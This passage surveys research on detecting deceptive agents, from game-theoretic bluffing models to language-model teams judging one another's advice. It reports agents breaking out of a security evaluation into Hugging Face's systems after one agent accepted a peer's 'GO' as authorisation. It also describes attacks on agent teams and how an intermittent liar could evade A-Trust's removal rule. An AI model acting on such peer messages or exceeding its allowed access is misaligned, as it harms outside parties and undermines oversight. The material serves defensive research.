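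A row player of depth 1 bluffs by playing the bottom row first. The column player infers table 2 and chooses the left column, losing 4 points. A column player of depth 2 recognises the bluff and responds with the right column, so the bluffer loses 2 points every round. The bluffer can't model such an opponent, so it attributes these moves to chance.

Alon and colleagues gave the defence to the bluffer. The players see their payoffs only at the end, so the reward test is no use during the game. The action test compares how often the column player chooses each column with how often a depth 0 player would, and it detects the mismatch. The bluffer then switches to the row with the better worst case. In table 1 that is the top row, where it can't lose and which an honest player would also choose. The column player adapts by choosing the middle column, and both score 0.

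In this game, the defence makes honest play the safest option, which protects an agent that was itself trying to deceive. The defensive policy also gives up much less payoff than it does in the ultimatum game. The safe row guarantees the row player at least 0, while rejecting every offer in the ultimatum game destroys money that both players could have shared.

### Too much depth produces suspicion

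Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, gave a responder depth 2 in the same ultimatum game. It recognised without either test that the depth 1 proposer was only pretending to play randomly, and it responded by misrepresenting its own preferences. A responder that would accept any offer acted as though it wanted at least 0.35, which led the greedier proposer to raise its offers.

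The extra depth was a disadvantage against simpler partners. The depth 2 responder needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random proposer, compared with two for a depth 0 responder, because it had to consider that random offers might be a trick.

The responder also lost money to the simple threshold proposers. Their low offers didn't fit its model of a clever proposer posing as random, so it classified these proposers as truly random and accepted most of their offers. Threshold proposers raise their offers only after a rejection, so the offers stayed low and the responder never got the evidence that would have shown its mistake.

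In these simulations, players almost always took the action they rated highest. When the researchers made every player's choices much noisier, the depth 2 responder still misjudged random proposers, but it now mistook them for clumsy depth 1 proposers and no longer saw an intention to deceive. The researchers conclude that noise alone doesn't explain why an agent sees malice in harmless behaviour. They suggest this misreading as a possible mechanism for paranoia in people, but their evidence comes entirely from simulated agents, and they propose testing the idea with human players.

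These errors arise because the responder assumes that its opponent is exactly one level below it. ℵ-IPOMDP makes the same assumption, so an opponent that is too simple can also trigger it, even though the agent already has a model of such an opponent. An agent that considered every level below its own, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agents do, could avoid this but would need more computation. Alon describes matching the depth of reasoning to the opponent and the situation as an unsolved problem.

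### From offers to messages

Messages would fit fairly naturally into an interactive POMDP, because an agent in this model can change another agent's beliefs only through what that agent observes, and a message is another observation.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to this by treating actions as signals. In its example, described earlier, a buyer feigns interest in the item it likes less by walking to a stall and taking that item while the seller watches. If the buyer values an apple at 6 points and an orange at 4, and the stalls are equally far away, it gives up 2 points by taking the orange to mislead the seller. It would give up nothing by merely claiming to prefer oranges. The deceiver in the ultimatum game also gives something up to mislead its opponent, by making a high opening offer. A deceiver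 that could send messages at no loss to itself could give up less to create a false impression, but a receiver would also have less reason to believe the messages.

Alon and colleagues note that if their players could talk, a warning might be enough to stop a deceiver before the responder retaliates. This would need a different model, and their example is the Communicative-IPOMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari introduced in 2019. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* uses formal logic to study lies as statements. Alon and colleagues didn't test their defence in either kind of model.

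The reward test looks like the easiest part to adapt. A robot that follows a teammate's reports could compare the number of new rooms it finds with the number it would expect from honest reports. It wouldn't need to decode the messages or see the sender move, so it might eventually notice lies that pass the action check, such as a false report about a corridor the sender doesn't need yet. But a low total wouldn't show which teammate had lied, and an unlucky map could also cause one.

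The threat is harder to transfer to the coverage task. In the ultimatum game, rejection leaves the proposer with less than it could have earned by making fair offers. In the coverage task, a team that stops listening takes away the intruder's extra reward from lying, but the intruder can still earn about as much as it would by staying silent. If honest messages would also earn it about that much, it can lie until the team catches it and be no worse off than if it had been honest. To deter such an intruder, the team would have to withhold something else the intruder needs, such as help with a task that no robot can do alone.

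## Experiments with language-model agents that judge one another's messages

The agents in the earlier experiments chose from a handful of moves or offers. Language-model agents write code, browse websites and place orders, and they read other agents' messages as ordinary text. A receiver can therefore understand a message without first learning what the sender's signals mean. But the earlier defences relied on things that these agents mostly lack, such as a shared policy and a fixed list of possible actions.

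### What changes when messages are text

A false report in the coverage task can only mislead the receiver about the map, but a text message can also contain instructions for the receiver. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the weakness of language-model teams to models treating every input as part of their context without checking whether it is reliable.

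*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised, and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code. The message didn't have to change the first agent's beliefs about the target. That agent should have checked whether the sender had authority to approve an attack, and none of the earlier defences includes that check.

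The action check also needs a shared value function, which language models don't have. A language-model receiver can instead prompt its own model to rate an action, but the rating is generated text and may change from one request to the next. Two copies of a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so an honest sender would often fail a test that required an exact match.

The actions a receiver can observe are mostly tool calls and their results. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, the receiver can look for the command and its output in the log. This could be better evidence than a robot gets from watching a teammate, because a log can cover everything the sender did. But the receiver needs access to the log, and the sender must not be able to alter it. Many messages also have no matching action. An agent that recommends a supplier or summarises a document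 may never do anything that the receiver could compare with its message.

Such advice is usually cheap talk. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses Crawford and Sobel's model as a benchmark for it, because a language-model adviser usually sees the relevant information before it writes and can't bind itself to a verified rule about what it will report. In the benchmark's exact solution for an adviser that wants the receiver's answer to be too high by 4% of the full range, four messages can be credible. They cover 1%, 17%, 33% and 49% of the range, from lowest to highest. Advice that the value is low goes against the adviser's interest and can be quite precise, while advice that it is high has to stay vague. A receiver can use this difference only if it knows what the adviser wants.

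### Whether models take a sender's motives into account

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this with methods from psychology. Their standard of comparison is a model of a rational listener, who asks why the speaker would have chosen to make this recommendation. The speaker cares about a mixture of the listener's reward and its own:

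R_joint(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

Here a is the action the listener might take, R_L is the listener's reward, R_S is the speaker's, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker chooses a message u with probability

P(u) ∝ exp( β Σₐ R_joint(a) π_L(a | u) )

where π_L(a | u) is the chance that a trusting listener would take action a after hearing u, and β sets how reliably the speaker picks the message that serves it best. The listener then applies Bayes' rule to work backwards from the message to the likely reward.

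Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the listener, the speaker earns a commission worth 1 if the listener buys it, not buying is worth 0 to both, and β is 2. A friend with λ = 0.9 would recommend a good product 88% of the time and a bad one 17% of the time, so the friend's recommendation raises the chance that the product is good from 50% to 84%. A stranger with λ = 0.2 would also recommend a good product 88% of the time, but would recommend a bad one 77% of the time, so the stranger's recommendation raises the chance only to 53%.

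The listener has theory of mind in the sense used here, because it predicts messages from what the speaker wants. Its theory of mind is limited because the speaker in the formula expects a trusting listener. A speaker that expected a suspicious listener might choose its words differently.

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in noisy images. After an initial guess, the model saw a number from another player who had an easier version of the task. The number was either deliberate advice or the other player's actual answer, which the model had supposedly spied on. Like people, both models shifted their estimates less towards advice than towards spied answers, and shifted them more when the two players shared rewards than when they competed.

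Asking the models to reason step by step made them easier to influence. In three of four cases, they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number. People moved 34% of the way when given advice and 37% when shown spied answers. The same model played both parts in each game, which may have made the sender unusually easy to predict.

In the second experiment, which is closer to the product example, the models received recommendations about finance, real estate and medicine from sixteen kinds of speaker, who varied in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain. For models that don't reason at length before answering, the effects of the recommendations correlated above 0.9 with their effects on people and above 0.78 with the rational model's predictions. Reasoning models matched the rational model's predictions less closely, with correlations between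 0.32 and 0.72.

These correlations show that a model's trust varies with the right factors, but not that its level of trust is right. Adding the same amount of unearned trust to every speaker would leave the correlation unchanged.

The results were much worse with realistic material. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos and asked the models to judge the speakers' intentions and incentives, and the quality of the products. The models' judgements correlated at less than 0.2 with the rational model's predictions, partly because the models lost track of the speaker's motives among the other details. A prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives improved the match considerably.

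### Agents that follow advice they can tell is bad

Robinson and colleagues tested newer models and measured what they did, not only what they judged. Six models (Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8) each acted as an agent with an outside adviser, played by GPT-5. The agent had to do one of three things:

- find a safe download of a video game among real websites, some of which carried viruses
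- choose the best of several real marketplace listings while avoiding a scam
- choose which of four code changes to merge, when only one of them properly fixed a security hole

The adviser had the correct solution and was instructed either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice. The agent wasn't told which, only that the messages were suggestions from an external adviser.

Without advice, the models averaged between 67.2% and 74.4% across the three kinds of task. Helpful advice raised the overall average by 19.9 percentage points, to 91.1%. Malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points, to about 31%. The fall was 50.0 points for websites, 46.1 for listings and 25.8 for code. Claude Opus 4.8 had both the largest fall of any model on any task (75 points, on websites) and the smallest (10 points, on code). Models that did well without advice weren't reliably better at resisting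 bad advice.

The sample was small, with four website tasks and ten of each of the other two types, so differences between individual models may not mean much. The agents also couldn't run the code they were judging. A coding agent that could run tests could check the advice without forming any opinion of the adviser.

Robinson and colleagues also asked each agent to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the task) to 1 (the best possible action). For every model, the average rating was below zero for malicious advice and above zero for helpful advice. So the agents often had the information they needed to reject bad advice, but followed it anyway. These are averages, so the agents may not have recognised every bad suggestion, but inability to judge the actions doesn't explain the whole fall.

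Robinson and colleagues used these ratings to build a "vigilance harness", a program around the model that decides whether the agent should listen to its adviser. Of the experiments with language models, this is the closest to a theory-of-mind defence. The harness treats each rating as evidence of what the adviser wants and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the adviser. It then weighs this estimate against an estimate of how well the agent would do alone.

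A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these two estimates interact. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be helpful or malicious at first. A helpful adviser's suggestions get a positive rating 90% of the time, and a malicious adviser's 20% of the time. Following a helpful adviser leads to success 95% of the time, and following a malicious one 5% of the time. After one positive rating, the adviser is 82% likely to be helpful, so following it should succeed about 79% of the time. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone should follow the advice, while one that succeeds 85% of the time should not. After one negative rating, the adviser is only 11% likely to be helpful, and both agents should ignore it.

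When the adviser was malicious, the harness helped agents recover to roughly the performance they had without advice, and it kept most of the benefit of good advice. Robinson and colleagues compared it with a simple prompt that made agents aware of the adviser's possible intentions. Such a prompt can also help.

Every rating comes from the agent's own model, so the harness has the same basic weakness as TrustCommNet, the defence for self-driving cars. An agent that can't see what is wrong with a code change will rate it highly, which will improve its opinion of the adviser. The adviser had a fixed aim in each task, so the tests don't show how the harness would deal with an adviser that built up trust before misleading the agent.

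### Scoring messages without modelling the sender

A-Trust, a defence developed by He and colleagues, checks messages for problems in six dimensions: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language. It does not consider the sender's motives. The researchers drew the dimensions from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what people can normally expect of a cooperative speaker.

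A-Trust doesn't ask a model for its opinion of the message. It measures *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the model's next step. A model calculates many sets of these weights in parallel, in units called heads. A-Trust works as follows:

1. A language model (Llama 3.1 8B by default) reads the task, the earlier messages and the new message.
2. For each head, A-Trust averages the attention that the model pays to the new message.
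3. Six small statistical classifiers, one per dimension, turn these averages into probabilities that the message breaks each standard.
4. If any probability is above the threshold for its dimension, the system blocks the message.

He and colleagues trained the classifiers on a dataset of over 20,000 messages, in which each bad message failed on exactly one dimension.

They then tested A-Trust against four attacks on teams of language-model agents. AiTM rewrites messages in transit so that the team refuses to do its task. AutoTransform gives one agent a malicious role description, AutoInject inserts errors into an agent's messages, and NetSafe spreads misinformation. Across four sets of questions and three ways of connecting the agents, A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages. GPT-4o, when asked directly to rate the messages, caught at most 68%. This comparison favours A-Trust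 somewhat, because its classifiers had training examples and GPT-4o had only a prompt.

The table gives results for physics questions with four fully connected agents. The last two columns show how often the team refused to answer for AiTM, and how often it answered wrongly for the other rows.

| Attack | Messages blocked | Failure rate without defence | Failure rate with A-Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
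| None | 9.6% | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| AiTM | 85.4% | 94.6% | 23.5% |
| AutoTransform | 80.5% | 68.3% | 47.9% |
| AutoInject | 87.7% | 74.5% | 49.1% |
| NetSafe | 82.7% | 63.9% | 46.8% |

The team of agents gets 39.6% of these questions wrong even without an attack, so AutoInject accounts for only part of the 49.1% failure rate with the defence in place. The attack adds about 10 points of error with the defence and about 35 without it. He et al. report that the defence lowers accuracy by less than 2% when there is no attack, but their results include some larger losses. On one set of programming problems, the error rate rose from 28.7% to 32.8%.

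A-Trust does not represent what a sender knows or wants, so it cannot identify who would benefit from a lie. It uses the same harmless role description for every agent when it evaluates a message. The most important kind of lie, one that is clear, relevant and well written, breaks only one of the six standards, factual accuracy, and the classifiers perform worst on that standard. At the chosen threshold, the factual classifier wrongly flagged 33% of acceptable messages. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to another model that can check claims using Google Search.

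If the system flags more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 questions, it also removes the agent from the team. This rule removed every attacker in the tests and no honest agents.

But those attackers misbehaved consistently. Suppose an attacker sends false messages half the time, and the system flags 85% of its false messages and 8% of its honest ones. On average, the system flags about 47% of the attacker's messages, far below the 80% limit, so the attacker can stay in the team indefinitely. The filter still blocks most of the false messages, but about one in seven gets through. He and colleagues argue that the filter and record together would expose an attacker that behaves well at first, though they didn't test one. They also argue that an attacker couldn't practise against the filter because it has no access to it. Mitchell and colleagues designed their omniscient attacker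 to avoid that assumption.

### Whether adding theory of mind helps a team

A receiver that judges messages by modelling the sender's mind needs a language model that can do this reliably. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) explain that the evidence on this is mixed because some researchers test whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others test whether it reaches them by the same kind of reasoning. A model can match people's answers without reasoning as they do. In one well-known study, GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief problems, about as many as six-year-old children. Other researchers found that models failed when such problems were changed in small ways that people would hardly notice.

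A defence needs correct predictions, whatever reasoning produces them. But an attacker can choose the situations in which it lies, so a model that predicts well in familiar cases but badly in slightly altered ones is a poor basis for a defence. Hu and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could keep track of what characters believed but struggled to work out what to do about it. Similarly, Robinson and colleagues' agents recognised bad advice and still acted on it.

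Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether a team does better when its members write down what they expect of one another. Three agents, with seven turns each, supplied a simulated city with food, medicine and security. Each district used 10 units of each resource per turn, and its health fell when any resource ran short. The agents had to share information about districts the others couldn't see.

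Kostka and Chudziak ran four versions of the team. In the basic version, agents wrote only a message and an action. The second version added a private section for each agent's beliefs about the others' plans. The third instead added a private section for each agent's beliefs about the city. A logic program checked these beliefs for contradictions and gave the agent up to three attempts to fix them. The fourth version had both additions.

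The results depended on the model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the districts healthy in every version, which left little room for improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with both additions. Llama 3.1 8B did best with beliefs about the other agents alone and got worse when the logic-checked beliefs were added. Weaker models often made wrong predictions about their teammates and coordinated badly as a result.

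Kostka and Chudziak didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant, and all five models are now old. Newer models would probably resemble GPT-4o here, and might need a harder task to show any effect. The experiment also had no deceptive agent, and the logic program checked whether an agent's own beliefs were consistent, not whether a teammate's message was true. So the study shows that asking agents to use theory of mind doesn't automatically improve a team, but it doesn't test whether doing so would help against a deceptive agent.

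In the pilot study *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B read conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. The student starts well, misses two deadlines and finally decides to work in industry. After each conversation, the models described each person's goals and assessed how much the two trusted each other, based on willingness, competence and safety.

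The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 3 according to how well they matched the first author's answers. After the missed deadlines, three of the four models scored 3 for the overall level of trust, and Mixtral scored 1. GPT-4o's output included a made-up part of a conversation in which the professor had asked for a clear methodological approach.

These scores are only a rough guide because they use a single person's answers as the standard. The student is unreliable but never tries to deceive anyone, so the task mostly tests judgement of competence, and the models had no decision to make. Debnath and colleagues also had a model play a professor who wants to win a student's trust. Its plan was sensible and included a warm reply, evidence of expertise and regular contact, but a deceiver could use the same plan before telling a lie.

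### Asking an agent to bet on what others will do

A more direct way to test an agent's model of other agents is to have it predict their next actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents make these predictions as explicit "bets", which a separate monitor compares with what happens. Frequent errors suggest that the agent's theory of mind is poor.

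In one example, a shop uses one agent to forecast sales, one to order stock and one to set prices. The forecaster predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles. The ordering agent buys a large stock, and the pricing agent raises prices by 250%, which destroys the demand. If the ordering agent had placed a bet first, it might have predicted that the pricing agent would cut prices. The monitor could then have caught the misunderstanding in a simulation, before the shop bought any consoles.

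The Brier score is a standard formula for scoring bets, though Reid and colleagues don't prescribe any formula. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Suppose the ordering agent gives a 70% chance that prices will fall, 20% that they will stay the same and 10% that they will rise. If they rise, its score is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9² = 1.34. An agent with no idea would give each outcome a probability of one third and score 0.67. Lower scores are better, so in this case the ordering agent would have done better with no model of its colleague.

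Reid and colleagues describe Hypothetical Minds, a 2024 design, as an example of a system that learns from its predictions. Its agent writes several hypotheses about another agent's strategy in plain language, scores each by how well it predicts that agent's behaviour, then keeps and refines the best ones. Unlike Alon and colleagues' simulated players, which had a fixed list of hypotheses, this agent can add new ones. That could help with a sender that fits none of the types the designers thought of.

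Bets could also become part of a defence. If a receiver usually predicts other agents well but one keeps surprising it, the receiver has reason to check that agent's messages. Reid and colleagues propose the test for systems where one organisation controls all the agents, and they exclude adversarial cases, so its value against a lying agent is untested.

Predicting what someone will do is also easier than working out why, and a defence needs the reason when circumstances change. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues use two games from cognitive science to test separately how well recent models predict players' actions and whether the models can apply the motives they infer, such as greed or dislike of risk, to new situations.

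### When the checker shares the sender's mistakes

A receiver that runs the same model as the sender should be good at predicting the sender's actions from what it would do in the same position, and the action check depends on this. But the two are also likely to share blind spots. If both misread a contract clause in the same way, the sender will have done what the receiver would have done, and the receiver will approve the mistake. This is an inference, as none of the studies described here tests whether such a check approves shared mistakes.

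Suppose agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. A receiver accepts an answer only if it matches its own. The table compares a receiver whose mistakes are independent of the sender's with a copy of the sender that repeats 80% of the sender's mistakes.

| | Independent receiver | Copy of the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver agree | 82% | 96% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 10% | 80% |
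| Share of accepted answers that are right | 98.8% | 91.7% |

The copy's approval is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than an independent receiver's, although the copy agrees with the sender more often, which could easily be mistaken for reliability. Without any check, 90% of the answers are right. Checking with a copy raises that by less than two percentage points, compared with almost nine for an independent receiver.

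There is some indirect evidence for the problem. Reid and colleagues call the general version "monoculture collapse" and warn that agents built on the same or similar models can fail together on the same input. They cite a 2024 study by Estornell and Liu, which found that debates between similar models tend to settle on the majority view. If the models share a misconception, adding more of them strengthens the wrong answer. Reid and colleagues treat agents' tendency to give in to one another during a discussion as a separate problem. Copies can make the same mistake even if they never communicate.

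This problem is worse with text than with a robot's report. To simulate the sender properly, the receiver has to read what the sender read. If the sender followed instructions hidden in a web page, a receiver that runs the same model and reads the same page may follow them too, or at least conclude that following them was reasonable.

A receiver that checks messages with a different model from the sender's may share fewer of the sender's mistakes, but it will predict the sender less accurately, and honest differences between the two models will cause more false positives. Different models may also share some training data, and so some mistakes. In tests by He and colleagues, A-Trust worked about as well when Llama 3.1 8B checked messages from GPT-4o agents as when it checked messages from Llama agents. This is encouraging, but A-Trust doesn't predict what the sender would do, and attackers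 introduced the errors in its tests.

A proper test would start with questions that a model reliably gets wrong. The researchers would have one copy of that model send its wrong answers to receivers running the same model, a related model and an unrelated one, and record how many each receiver accepted. They would also need to measure how often each receiver rejected correct answers.

### Evidence from systems in use

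These studies tested their defences in experiments, and none reports a theory-of-mind defence in a deployed system. Robinson and colleagues write that they know of no earlier attempt to make agents more vigilant in realistic tasks. The test closest to real use was by He and colleagues, who used MetaGPT, a framework in which agents act as product manager, architect, project manager and engineer to write software together. They attacked each role in turn, and A-Trust caught at least 84% of the malicious messages. MetaGPT is a working framework, but the tasks came from benchmarks and the researchers planted the attacks.

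The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence that the danger is real because it wasn't a planned test of whether agents trust one another too much. It also suggests a gap in the vigilance harness, which rates advice by how much it helps with the agent's task. Attacking an outside company might well have helped the agents with their task, so the harness could have given the "GO" message a good rating and treated its sender as more trustworthy.
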